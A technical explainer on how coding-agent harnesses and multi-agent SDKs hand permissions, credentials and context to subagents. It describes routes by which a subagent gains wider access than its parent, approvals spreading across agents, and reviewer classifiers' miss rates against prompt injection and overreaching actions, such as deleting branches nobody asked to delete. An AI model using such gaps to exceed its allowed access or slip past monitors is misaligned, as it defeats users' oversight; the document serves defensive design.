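When the main conversation is in `default` mode, a subagent's setting can loosen the rules. Suppose the user wants to review every edit, and the project defines a subagent called `fixer` with `permissionMode: acceptEdits`. The main agent must ask before it changes `tax.py`, but it can start `fixer` without asking. `fixer` can then change the file, and use `rm`, `mv` and `sed` on most files in the project, without a prompt. If *E* includes only what each agent can do without anyone's consent, *E*(child) is not a subset of *E*(parent).

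The gap is wider in `dontAsk` mode, which Anthropic recommends for automated pipelines where the developer decides in advance what Claude may do. In this mode, Claude Code refuses every call that would need a prompt. If the developer has approved only reading and `npm test`, the main agent cannot edit `tax.py`. But by the documented rules it can start `fixer`, which runs in its own mode and can make the edit. Denying the `Agent` tool prevents this because the session can't start subagents. A subagent definition stored in the repository, unlike one from a plugin, can set a permission mode, so anyone who relies on `dontAsk` needs to check those files.

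### Codex reapplies the user's live choices

Codex has a sandbox and a separate approval policy, which can require Codex to ask before running something outside the sandbox. A user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session, as OpenAI (2026) explained in a May article about its own use of Codex.

A Codex subagent's file can replace the sandbox the subagent would otherwise inherit. According to OpenAI's June 2026 documentation, Codex then reapplies any sandbox and approval choices the user has made during the session, even if the file sets different defaults. These choices include `/permissions` changes and the `--yolo` flag, which gives Codex full access.

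Whether a read-only agent stays read-only therefore depends on how its parent got wider access. In OpenAI's code-review example, the `reviewer` agent's file sets a read-only sandbox. If the parent can write only because of a setting in its configuration file, `reviewer` stays read-only. If the user started the session with `--yolo` or widened access through `/permissions`, that live choice overrides the agent's file and `reviewer` can write. In the June edition of the example, all three agents, including `docs_researcher`, are read-only, and all three would lose that limit under `--yolo`. The forum user's conclusion that a child's file cannot safely narrow a more powerful parent's access is correct only when that access comes from a live choice.

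The rule should also apply when the session is stricter than the subagent's file. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* suggests switching a session to read-only through `/permissions` for planning. Codex would then make a subagent read-only even if its file allows writing.

Administrators can set limits that users cannot override, such as restricting sessions to the read-only and workspace-write sandboxes. This restriction rules out `--yolo` for the parent and so for its children. Codex keeps a signed copy of the limits it fetches from OpenAI's service. According to OpenAI, if the fetch fails and Codex has no valid copy, it continues without the limits from that service. An organisation that depends on these limits may want to install them locally as well.

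A read-only sandbox restricts what a Codex subagent can do on its own. Under some approval policies, the subagent can ask to run a command outside the sandbox, so it may still overwrite `tax.py` if the user or a reviewing model approves. Claude Code has an optional sandbox for shell commands, but its subagent definitions have no field for changing it, so a developer who wants a tighter sandbox for one subagent needs another method.

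### Where a subagent's request goes

In an interactive session, a subagent's permission request normally goes to the user. Claude Code pauses the main conversation while a foreground subagent runs and passes the subagent's prompts to the user. A background subagent's prompts also appear in the main session, labeled with the subagent's name. The user can approve the call or press Esc to refuse it without stopping the subagent.

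Codex can show an approval request from a subagent while the user is looking at a different thread. A label identifies the source thread, and the user can press `o` to open it before answering. This helps because a command such as `rm -rf build` may be reasonable for one subagent's task but not another's.

In non-interactive runs, no one is there to approve requests. In `claude -p` and SDK runs that start in `default` mode, Claude Code refuses a call that needs approval unless an allow rule, a hook, the `canUseTool` function or a tool designated for permission requests approves it. In Codex, an action that needs approval fails, and the error goes back to the parent workflow. The parent can then change its plan or report the problem, but the error doesn't let it approve the action.

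In Claude Code, neither messages between agents nor subagents' reports count as the user's approval. Claude Code adds a header to returned reports stating that any approval claimed in them carries no authority from the user. It also scans each report before the main agent reads it. If the text imitates a Claude Code system message, the scan inserts a backslash so that it reads as ordinary text. If the report mentions a setting such as `bypassPermissions`, the scan adds a warning line but doesn't change the wording. Anthropic stresses that the scan doesn't assess whether the content is malicious, and that any tool call the report prompts must still pass the session's permission checks.

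### An approval can spread from a subagent to the whole session

When a background subagent in Claude Code asks for permission, the user can often choose an answer that lasts beyond the one call. Claude Code applies that answer to the whole session, including the main conversation. For example, a user might allow a test-runner subagent to run `npm install` for the rest of the session, thinking only of that subagent. The main agent and its other subagents can then also run the command without asking, provided they have a shell.

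Approvals can also extend from one agent to another in Codex. Its execution policy is a set of rules about which commands may run, and a user who approves a command can save a rule that allows every command with the same beginning. Each subagent used to load its own copy of the policy when it started. Since the code change *fix(subagents) share execpolicy by default (#13702)*, parent and child normally share one policy object in memory, so a rule saved for either one immediately applies to both. Codex also writes the rule to a file that later sessions can load.

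Codex shares the policy only if parent and child read their rules from the same configuration folders and have the same administrator requirements for commands. Otherwise the child loads its own policy. An integration test in the change checks that an approval saved for a spawned subagent reaches the parent. The developers argued that threads with the same permissions should share policy changes, but they expected to rethink the design as Codex's permission system changed.

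Shared rules save the user from answering the same question for every agent, but they also apply any broad rule to every agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox, where such a command can do almost anything the user can. They also found a configuration file that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which would let an agent start a second Codex without the first one's restrictions.

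### How Claude Code's auto mode reviews delegated work

In auto mode, a second model called the classifier takes the user's place for most approvals. Claude Code first applies its allow, ask and deny rules, then approves read-only actions and most edits in the working directory without review. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands and network requests. A subagent with an editing tool can therefore change `tax.py` without approval from the user or the classifier.

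The classifier checks a subagent's work at three points. Before the subagent starts, the classifier reads the task description and can block the launch. While the subagent runs, each of its actions goes through the same rules and review, in the same order, as the main agent's actions. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its actions and report before the parent reads the report.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains why the check at launch is necessary. Suppose a user asks to tidy up old branches, and the main agent tells a subagent to delete every remote branch older than a month. In the subagent's transcript, the main agent's instruction takes the place of a user message, so the deletions look authorised. At launch, the classifier can still detect that the main agent chose to delete remote branches without being asked. To keep launches from skipping this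 check, auto mode sets aside any rule that allows `Agent` calls in advance. It also sets aside rules that allow all shell commands.

The final check covers a subagent that started with a harmless task but then followed an instruction planted in something it read. If the classifier finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the report, with a security warning at the top. If the classifier is unavailable, the report arrives with a note that the parent should verify the work. The check runs after the subagent has acted, so it can protect the parent from a misleading report but can't undo a bad command.

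Claude Code's own requests to the classifier include the user's messages, the project's instruction files and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. They leave out tool results so that text planted in a file or web page can't influence the classifier directly, and a separate probe scans those results for suspicious instructions. Anthropic also removed the agent's prose to keep the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks useful background. If an agent cancels job `abc123`, for example, the classifier may not know whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up.

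The classifier also treats a limit the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", as a reason to block matching actions. It rereads the conversation each time, so it can lose the limit when Claude Code shortens a long transcript. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

After auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, it pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A `claude -p` run usually has no user to ask. In Anthropic's original design, Claude Code ended such a run at that threshold, but by November 2026 Claude Code refused the action and let the agent continue.

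### Codex Auto-review works at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's Auto-review, released in April 2026, uses a separate Codex agent to answer requests that would otherwise interrupt the user, mainly requests to run something outside the sandbox. Commands that stay inside the sandbox run without review. The reviewer considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. If it refuses, it gives a reason so that the working agent can look for a safer method. Codex stops the run after repeated refusals.

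The reviewer sees more than Claude Code's classifier does. According to OpenAI, it typically receives relevant tool outputs and some of the working agent's messages, along with the user's messages and the exact request. This gives it more evidence about why an action is necessary but also exposes it to text an attacker may have planted. Codex does not give the reviewer the session's saved command rules because, according to a comment in the source code, they could influence the reviewer or silently approve commands the reviewer itself runs.

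Auto-review relies on the sandbox to contain a subagent until it asks for more access. Trębacz and colleagues don't describe separate checks for when an agent delegates work or a subagent returns its report. They warn that an agent hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions. In tests, human and automated attackers also misled the reviewer into approving commands.

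Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. In manual mode, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

### How often the reviewing models make mistakes

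Anthropic and OpenAI have both published error rates, but neither gives separate figures for subagents. Anthropic's figures below come from the first version of auto mode, whose classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the default in November was Sonnet 5. OpenAI's figures come from a reviewer that ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with little reasoning.

| Reviewer | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
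| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Real requests to leave the sandbox, from March 2026 | Approved 99.1% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic actions that went beyond the user's request | Missed 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | Missed 0.7% |

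The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to everyday mistakes because it comes from real sessions, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Codex's 9.7% comes from synthetic cases, so it doesn't show that Auto-review is the better reviewer. Auto-review's prompt injection result covers code execution, theft of secrets and uploads to outside services. When OpenAI added destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate rose to 9.8%, although the researchers often agreed with the reviewer's assessment that the missed cases weren't serious enough to block.

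Anthropic's figures also show how much a reviewer's errors depend on its tuning. Its classifier starts with a quick yes-or-no decision. Alone, this stage blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of real overreaching actions. A slower stage then reconsiders whatever the first stage blocked, which cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. The same error could occur when an agent delegates, because a parent agent's instruction can look like the user's consent.

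Human reviewers make mistakes too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap is large, though developers guarding a live system might do better than testers with no code of their own at risk. The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

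Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the tester study because users chose their own mode, and people who approve calls manually may be doing riskier work.

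The classifier looks worse in tests with deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Part of the second test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen, which suggests the improvement wasn't limited to known examples.

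Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products in July 2026, using 72 prompt injection scenarios with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access, so Auto-review cut the success rate by roughly two-thirds. The Claude result is much weaker evidence of auto mode's effect, because the models themselves resisted almost every attack, with only 0.09% succeeding even in `bypassPermissions`.

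## How do files and credentials reach a subagent?

Most subagents on a developer's computer can reach the same files and credentials as their parent, even though nobody chose to grant that access. The harness runs every agent's commands under the user's own account, and the operating system gives every program run under an account the same access unless something restricts it. Tool lists and approval rules determine whether a command starts, but not which files it opens once it is running.

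### Every agent runs as the same user

When the code searcher in the web shop runs a shell command, the harness starts a new process, or running program. The process belongs to the user who started the harness, so it can open anything that user can open, including SSH keys, cloud logins and the project's `.env` file, where developers commonly keep passwords and settings. It also starts with a copy of the harness's environment variables, which are named values such as `DATABASE_URL` that programs read for their configuration. The parent's commands start in the same way, so the operating system does not distinguish between the two agents.

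Local `.env` files often hold live keys. Ideally developers would use only test credentials on their own machines, but smaller services may have no test mode, and imitating them locally takes a lot of work (*claude code can consume transmit and compromise your env files*, 2026).

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested what subagents inherit in Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0, using the same model in all three products and three permission modes in each. In all 45 runs, a subagent could write a file outside the project if and only if its parent could. Each combination of product and mode had only five runs.

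The researchers also found that under every harness, a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user, including API keys. When they asked the agent to read such a secret, it printed the value in all five Codex runs and four of five Claude Code runs. In Gemini CLI, it masked the value each time before printing it. No harness blocked the read, so the masking depended on the model's behavior.

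According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, Claude Code copies the values in the `env` block of a settings file into its process environment, and the programs it starts inherit them. A subagent definition has no field for environment variables, so a developer can't use it to give a test-running subagent a password that the rest of the session lacks.

### Removing secrets before a command starts

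*Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex can filter environment variables with a setting called `shell_environment_policy`. Codex starts with all the parent's variables, a minimal set or none. It can then drop variables whose names contain words such as KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, drop any that match the developer's own patterns, and keep only those on an allowlist. Finally, it sets any values the developer has supplied.

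The name filter would remove `STRIPE_SECRET_KEY` but not `DATABASE_URL`, which often contains a password. An allowlist avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on secrets having recognisable names. According to OpenAI's June 2026 documentation, a custom agent's file can override the same settings as an ordinary session's configuration, which suggests that each Codex subagent could have its own environment policy.

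Claude Code normally passes all its environment variables to the programs it starts. If the user sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB=1`, it leaves out API keys, tokens and other values it recognises as secrets, according to Claude How-To's *security hardening*. Claude Code's own process keeps them. Given what Li and colleagues found about processes of the same user, the setting protects a key only if the program can't inspect the Claude Code process.

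By default, commands run in Claude Code's shell sandbox inherit the full environment and can still read `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws/credentials`, as Jiangren's *Claude Code Sandboxing* warns. Since version 2.1.187, developers have been able to list credential files and environment variables under `sandbox.credentials`, which the blog Arrange Act Assert recommends setting up first. Claude Code then blocks sandboxed commands from reading the listed files and unsets the listed variables before each command runs.

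It can also mask a credential by giving the command a placeholder, which a proxy replaces with the real value when the request goes out. Masking suits a token that a program sends in a web request. It probably won't work for many database passwords, because the database client often uses the password to calculate a reply to the server instead of sending the password itself.

Anthropic says the programs a sandboxed command launches are under the same limits, so an install script can't escape by starting another program. But the shell sandbox covers only shell commands and what they launch. Anthropic offers a separate sandbox runtime that encloses the whole Claude Code process, including file tools, MCP servers and hooks. With the shell sandbox alone, a subagent that can't print `~/.aws/credentials` from the shell might still open it with `Read`, unless a deny rule prevents that. These settings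 apply to the whole session, so they restrict both the parent and its subagents.

A program that starts each coding agent separately can give each one different environment variables. Bernstein's *env isolation* describes an orchestrator that passes each agent a basic set of variables plus the keys for its own model provider, such as `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` for Claude Code. The orchestrator leaves out all other variables, including database addresses and cloud keys, unless the user adds them.

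### Shared and separate MCP logins

An MCP server can let a subagent use an account without giving the subagent the password. In Claude Code, the `mcpServers` field of a subagent definition can name a server the session already has or define a new one inline.

If the subagent's `mcpServers` field names a server, the subagent shares the parent's connection to it. For example, if the user logged in to the issue tracker with an account that can close issues, the code searcher uses that account too, and the tracker records both agents' requests under one name. Subagents inherit the session's MCP tools even when `mcpServers` omits the tracker, so a developer who wants to withhold the tracker's tools has to remove them with the subagent's tool lists.

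With an inline definition, Claude Code connects to the server when the subagent starts and disconnects when it finishes. The parent never receives the server's tools. A developer can use this to give the subagent a more limited login, such as a token that only allows reading issues. But the login can also allow more than any the parent has. The parent then gains that access too, because it can start the subagent and tell it what to do with the account.

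An inline server definition can contain a command to run. In Anthropic's example, `npx` fetches and starts a package that controls a browser. A subagent definition in a newly cloned repository could therefore launch a program on the user's computer. Since version 2.1.238, Claude Code has loaded inline servers from a project's agent files only after the user has trusted the folder each file came from. Trust in a parent folder doesn't count, and neither does the automatic trust that `claude -p` and SDK sessions have for hooks in settings files. The check doesn't apply to servers the user has already configured, or to definitions from the user's home directory, the launch command or managed settings.

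Hooks in a project's subagent definitions follow the same trust rule, but the result can be less safe. For example, Anthropic's database subagent relies on a hook to reject commands that change data. In an untrusted folder, Claude Code skips the hook but still starts the subagent with its shell, and records the problem only in the debug log. This could easily happen in a nightly `claude -p` job. Moving the hook to a settings file avoids the problem, because Claude Code automatically trusts hooks in settings files during non-interactive sessions.

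Claude Code ignores MCP servers in a plugin's subagent definitions, so the plugin's author has to put the server in the plugin's own MCP configuration. The server is then available whenever the plugin is enabled, not just to one subagent. The rule is meant to limit what plugin subagents bring with them, but it can lead an author to share a login more widely.

A Codex subagent inherits its parent's MCP servers if its own file lists none. The file for OpenAI's `browser_debugger` lists a server that controls Chrome. If that copy of Chrome is signed in to the web shop's admin site, the subagent can use the site with the signed-in user's account. OpenAI doesn't explain whether an agent that lists its own servers also keeps its parent's, so a developer who wants to withhold the tracker should check that the subagent can't access it.

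### Worktrees separate edits, not access

A git worktree is a second working folder for the same repository, with its own files and branch. If a Claude Code subagent's definition includes `isolation: worktree`, the subagent works in a temporary worktree, so several agents can edit code without overwriting each other's changes. By default, the worktree starts from the repository's default branch on the server. It doesn't contain the parent's uncommitted edits, so a test runner there may test the wrong version of the code.

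Claude Code makes four checks to keep an isolated subagent out of the main checkout, the user's original folder. As Anthropic describes them, Claude Code blocks:

- edits to files in the main checkout with the file tools
- commands whose working directory is the main checkout, or that it can't confirm is elsewhere
- commands that redirect git into the main checkout
- commands whose text is too unclear to show that any git operation stays in the worktree

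The worktree checks don't track which files a shell command writes, so they don't stop a subagent from using `cp` or shell redirection to overwrite `tax.py` in the main checkout. The usual permission and sandbox rules still apply. The worktree checks don't cover reading either. A fresh worktree has no `.env` file, because git doesn't track it, but the original is three folders up if the worktree is in the default location. On Windows, PowerShell commands get only the check on their working directory.

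Some projects deliberately copy secrets into worktrees. A `.worktreeinclude` file lists untracked files, often `.env`, that Claude Code copies into every worktree it creates with git. The list applies to all subagents, so a password needed by a subagent that runs tests also goes to one that only searches code, if both use worktrees.

Worktrees also share the repository's `.git` directory. If the user permanently approves a shell command in a worktree session, Claude Code normally saves that approval in the main checkout. The approval then applies in every worktree of the repository, and it remains after Claude Code deletes the worktree where the user gave it.

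In an interactive session with agent teams enabled, a subagent that Claude starts with a name becomes a teammate. The teammate works in the main session's folder, even if its definition specifies a worktree, unless the call that starts it also specifies isolation.

### Containers and cloud machines

A container gives programs their own view of the file system and running processes. An agent inside it can't open the user's home directory unless someone shares that folder with the container, and it starts with only the environment variables passed to it. A container takes more work to set up than a worktree, but it restricts what the agent can read as well as what it can write.

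Claude Code on the web runs sessions in a sandbox away from the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, written when the service was new, the sandbox holds a limited git credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. When the agent pushes code, the proxy checks the credential and the contents of the request, including whether the push goes to the permitted branch. It then adds the real token and forwards the request to GitHub. A compromised program in the sandbox can't steal the token, though it could still push bad code to that branch.

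Each session has a sandbox and a limited credential, which separate it from the user's computer. Subagents within a session presumably share both, so a developer who wants to separate two agents would need to run them in different sessions.

### What the conversation carries

Context can carry secrets past all of these controls. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) defines three ways to start a subagent's memory: with all of the parent's memory, a selected part of it or none. A Claude Code fork starts with all of it, so if the parent has already opened `.env`, the fork has the file's passwords in its context.

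When the parent writes a task for a fresh subagent, it in effect chooses what to pass on, which might include a database password. Most fresh subagents also load the user's personal instruction files, where people sometimes keep notes about servers and accounts. Setting `omitClaudeMd: true` leaves out both the user's and the project's instruction files, and the built-in Explore and Plan agents already skip them.

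A fresh context is also weak protection if the subagent has an unrestricted shell. Claude Code saves subagents' transcripts in the user's home directory and keeps them for 30 days by default. A later subagent could search those files for a password that an earlier one printed.

According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference*, an ordinary subagent starts with a clean context by default, but one attached to a thread in a messaging service receives a copy of the parent's conversation. The caller can prevent this by requesting `context: "isolated"`. If a requested copy would be too large, OpenClaw starts the subagent with a clean context and reports this.

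### OpenClaw merges stored logins

OpenClaw stores credentials, such as API keys for model providers, in authentication profiles. According to its current documentation, *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, OpenClaw uses the subagent's agent ID to identify which configured agent it runs as, then loads that agent's profiles. It also adds shared profiles as a fallback, but uses the agent's own if the two conflict.

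In OpenClaw, a subagent that runs under its parent's ID has the same logins as its parent. A subagent with a different ID has its own logins, plus any shared logins that its own don't override. For example, a developer can give a research agent a cheaper model account to use instead of the company's shared one. If the developer later deletes the research agent's own login, OpenClaw falls back to the company account, so the agent still has access.

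OpenClaw has no setting that keeps the shared profiles away from a particular agent, and it describes full isolation as not supported yet. A developer can still keep a sensitive login out of the shared set and store it only with the agent that needs it. The caller can also pass `sandbox: "require"`, which makes OpenClaw refuse to start a child that isn't in a sandbox but doesn't change how OpenClaw merges the profiles.

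### Example: a test runner that needs one password

Suppose the web shop needs a subagent to run `npm test`. The tests connect to a database, so the subagent needs a database password and no other secret. The session's environment contains the live database's administrator login, a tracker token, a payment key and the key for the model provider. The user's home directory also holds cloud and SSH keys.

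With full inheritance, the developer just starts the subagent. The tests pass, but any command the runner executes can reach all of those secrets. Limiting the runner's tools doesn't help, because it needs a shell. Codex's name filter would remove the token and both keys if their names contain the words it matches. It would leave `DATABASE_URL`, which gives administrator access to the live database.

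To give the runner its own login, the developer creates a database account that can use only a disposable test database. They then set up a separate harness in a container with a copy of the project, including the parent's latest edits. The container receives the new database login and the model key, and it can connect only to the test database and the model provider. The parent starts this harness with a script and reads the test results from its output.

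| What the runner's commands can reach | Full inheritance | Own login in a container |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Live database, as administrator | Test database only |
| Tracker token and payment key | Yes | No |
| Cloud and SSH keys | Yes, unless a sandbox blocks them | No |
| Model provider's key | Yes | Yes, unless the harness hides it |
| Parent's project files | Yes | A copy |

The container still holds one secret that the tests don't need, which is the key the harness uses to call its model. The developer could keep that key outside the container with a proxy that adds it to each request, much as Anthropic's proxy does for git.

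A lighter option in Claude Code is an inline MCP server with a single tool that runs the tests. The subagent gets that tool and `Read` but no shell, and the server starts the tests with only the test database's login in their environment. The login then stays out of the subagent's context unless a test prints it. But the tests still run under the user's account, so a parent that can edit them can write one that reads the cloud keys. This option therefore protects better against a misled subagent than against a misled parent.

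The login can also be temporary. Claude Code's hooks can run one script when a particular subagent starts and another when it stops, so the developer could create the database account for each run and delete it afterwards. Anthropic's example limits the setup script to the database subagent but runs the cleanup script whenever any subagent stops. If the developer copied it unchanged and the code searcher finished first, the cleanup script could delete the test runner's login mid-test. Naming the test runner in both hooks prevents this.

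## How do orchestration frameworks set permissions in handoffs and delegated calls?

An orchestration framework is a library for building applications from several agents. Programmers write the agents and choose their tools in code. Most coding agents start a subagent with some version of its parent's tools, but many frameworks give each agent its own tool list, so an agent can pass work to another agent that is allowed to do more.

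Suppose the web shop adds a support chat where a triage agent answers every customer first. This agent can look up orders but has no refund tool, so it can send customers to a refund agent that does. The design is sensible because the agent that talks to every customer can't issue refunds. But authority grows as the work moves along the chain, instead of narrowing.

### Handoffs and agents as tools

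In a handoff, the receiving agent takes over the conversation and answers the user. When a developer sets up an agent as a tool, the calling agent sends it a task, gets a result and writes the reply itself. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* advises developers to choose between the two by deciding which agent should be responsible for the final answer.

Docker Agent has separate tools for delegated calls and handoffs. According to Docker's *Handoff Tool*, `transfer_task` delegates a task and collects the result, while `handoff` changes the session so that the receiving agent talks directly with the user. A coding subagent that searches a repository and reports back is handling a delegated call.

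The choice between a handoff and a delegated call doesn't determine what the second agent may do. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for Python and TypeScript, the refund agent uses its own tools either way. The patterns differ in how much of the conversation the refund agent reads, which automatic checks run, and which agent receives the customer's next message.

### A handoff in the Agents SDK, step by step

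A developer defines each agent separately, with its own instructions, tools and list of agents it may hand off to, as OpenAI's *Agent definitions* explains. The application then starts a run, which normally handles one turn of the conversation. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a run as a loop that continues until an agent gives a final answer. If a customer writes "I was charged twice for order 881", the run could go like this:

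1. The SDK sends the message to the triage agent's model, along with that agent's instructions and tools. One of the tools is `transfer_to_refund_agent`, which the SDK created from the handoff list.
2. The model calls `find_order`. The SDK runs the tool and adds the result to the history.
3. The model calls `transfer_to_refund_agent`. The SDK adds a short message naming the new agent and makes the refund agent the current one.
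4. The SDK calls the refund agent's model with the refund agent's instructions and tools, plus the conversation so far.
5. The refund agent calls `issue_refund` and then writes to the customer, which ends the run.

From step 4 on, the triage agent's tools no longer apply. If the refund agent doesn't have `find_order`, it can read the result of the first lookup but can't look up another order. The SDK doesn't merge or compare the two tool lists.

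The model decides whether to hand off, but the developer's handoff list acts as an allowlist of destinations. OpenAI's *Handoffs* explains that a handoff built with the standard helper always goes to the agent the developer named. With `isEnabled`, a developer can also hide a handoff from the model until a condition is met. The shop could use this to offer refunds only to customers who have logged in.

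The model can attach details to a handoff, such as the reason `duplicate_charge` and the priority `high` in OpenAI's example. The SDK can check their format and pass them to the developer's code, which might log them. The model writes these details itself, so they don't prove that the shop charged anyone twice.

After the run, the application chooses which agent gets the customer's next message. OpenAI's *Results and state* recommends reusing the last agent if the specialist should stay in control. The customer's message then goes straight to the agent with the refund tool, without passing through the triage agent. If the application instead starts every turn with the triage agent, that agent sees each message first but must hand the customer over again each time.

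### What the receiving agent reads

By default, the receiving agent gets the entire conversation, including the earlier agent's tool calls and their results. If `find_order` returned the customer's address and a staff note about suspected fraud, the refund agent reads both. It also reads any instruction that someone planted in a tool result.

A developer can change this with an input filter, a function that receives the history and returns an edited version. OpenAI supplies one called `remove_all_tools`, which it describes as removing tool calls from the history. Despite the name, the receiving agent keeps its tools, so the refund agent can still pay. The filter presumably also leaves ordinary messages in place, so the refund agent would still see the customer's address if the triage agent had repeated it in a reply.

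Filters have two other limits that matter if a developer uses them to withhold private data. A filter on a particular handoff replaces the run's general filter for that handoff. If the general filter removes card numbers but the refund handoff has its own filter that doesn't, the card numbers go through. Filters also don't work when OpenAI's servers store the conversation, according to the Python source code that OpenAI published by April 2026, so an application that needs a filter has to manage the history itself.

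The SDK can also fold the earlier transcript into a single assistant message. This changes the form of the history, so developers shouldn't rely on it to remove sensitive information. Version 0.6.0 of the Python package turned the feature on by default, and version 0.7.0 turned it off again, according to the release notes *pypi openai-agents 0.7.0*. In April 2026 it was still an optional beta.

### The run context is shared

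Besides the conversation, each run can have a run context, an object that the application creates and the models don't see. OpenAI suggests using it for information about the logged-in user, database clients and other things the tools' code needs. OpenAI's *Context Management* says every tool call and hook can read or change it.

A handoff stays within the same run, so the triage agent's tools and the refund agent's tools work with the same object. If that object holds a client for the shop's payment service, the code behind `find_order` could use the client too. The triage agent's model can reach the client only if a tool's code allows it. A fixed lookup function doesn't, but a tool that runs code the model wrote might.

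Tools can also change the context, including the customer's identity. Suppose the application stores the customer number at login, and the triage agent has a tool that updates it from the chat. Someone could type another customer's number, and `issue_refund` would treat that number as the logged-in customer's. The application should set the identity once, from the login, and give no agent a tool that can overwrite it.

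### Calling the refund agent as a tool

When the refund agent is set up as a tool, the triage agent's tool list includes an entry such as `refund_specialist`. The triage agent's model calls this tool with a task, and the SDK runs the refund agent inside that call. The refund agent can use its own tools and take several steps before returning its answer to the triage agent, which replies to the customer.

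By default, the input is a single string, so the refund agent might receive only "Customer was charged twice for order 881, refund $40", without the customer's messages or the result of `find_order`. This limits its exposure to text written by the customer, but it also means the refund agent can't check whether the triage agent misunderstood. A developer can require separate fields for the order number and amount, which makes the request easier to check, but the values could still be wrong.

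The developer can also use a function to return only one part of the result, such as a payment reference.

OpenAI also shows developers how to write the nested call by hand when they need more control. Its short example starts the second agent without passing on the run context. If a developer copied that pattern for refunds, `issue_refund` would have no customer number to check, so the developer needs to pass the context explicitly in the call.

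A single tool can give an agent broad permissions. The Python SDK has an experimental tool that lets an agent send work to Codex. In OpenAI's example, Codex can write to the workspace, has network access and never asks for approval. A support agent with this tool could get Codex to edit files and run shell commands, even though the agent's own tool list includes no editing or shell tool. If the developer sets the environment variables for the Codex process, it doesn't inherit the application's.

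### Some guardrails don't run after a handoff

Guardrails are automatic checks that can stop a run. Input guardrails check what the user sent, output guardrails check the final answer, and tool guardrails check the arguments or results of a particular function tool. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* (November 2026 edition) says that an agent's input guardrails run only if it is the first agent in the chain, and its output guardrails run only if it produces the final output.

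| Guardrail | Triage hands off to the refund agent | Triage calls the refund agent as a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Triage agent's input | Runs | Runs |
| Triage agent's output | Doesn't run | Runs |
| Refund agent's input | Doesn't run | Probably runs |
| Refund agent's output | Runs | Probably runs |
| Tool guardrail on `issue_refund` | Runs | Runs |

The two "probably" entries are based on how the SDK nests the call. The refund agent is the first and last agent in its own run, so its guardrails should apply there.

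A developer might put the fraud check in the refund agent's input guardrail, because that agent issues the refunds. The guardrail wouldn't run on the message that led to the handoff. It would run on the next turn if the refund agent stayed in control, because that agent would start the turn. A test that starts with the refund agent would therefore pass, even though most customers reach that agent through a handoff, when the check doesn't run.

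An input guardrail can run in parallel with the agent to save time, but the agent may call a tool before the guardrail rejects the input. For tasks that move money, the guardrail should finish before the agent starts.

### Approvals cover the whole run

Approvals are more consistent than guardrails because a developer attaches them to tools. If `issue_refund` needs approval, the SDK pauses the run before the call and gives the application a list of pending requests, each with the agent's name, the tool and the arguments. The application approves or rejects the call and resumes the same run. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, this works the same way after a handoff and inside a nested agent.

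When an agent serves as a tool, the developer can require approval before the triage agent calls `refund_specialist`, before the refund agent calls `issue_refund`, or both. Approval at the second call is more informative because the reviewer sees the order number and refund amount, instead of a task that the triage agent wrote.

A developer can also write a function that decides which calls need approval. In one of OpenAI's examples, an email needs approval if its subject contains the word "refund". The model writes the subject, so a refund email with the subject "Your payment" would go out without review. A rule based on the refund amount is harder to avoid, because the tool pays the same amount that the rule checks. The rule still needs a running total, or the agent could make three $90 refunds without approval under a $100 limit.

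The reviewer's answer can apply to more than one call. If the application approves a tool with the "always approve" option, the decision covers every later call to that tool in the run, even if the application saves the run and resumes it later. A manager who means to allow one $150 refund could therefore allow several.

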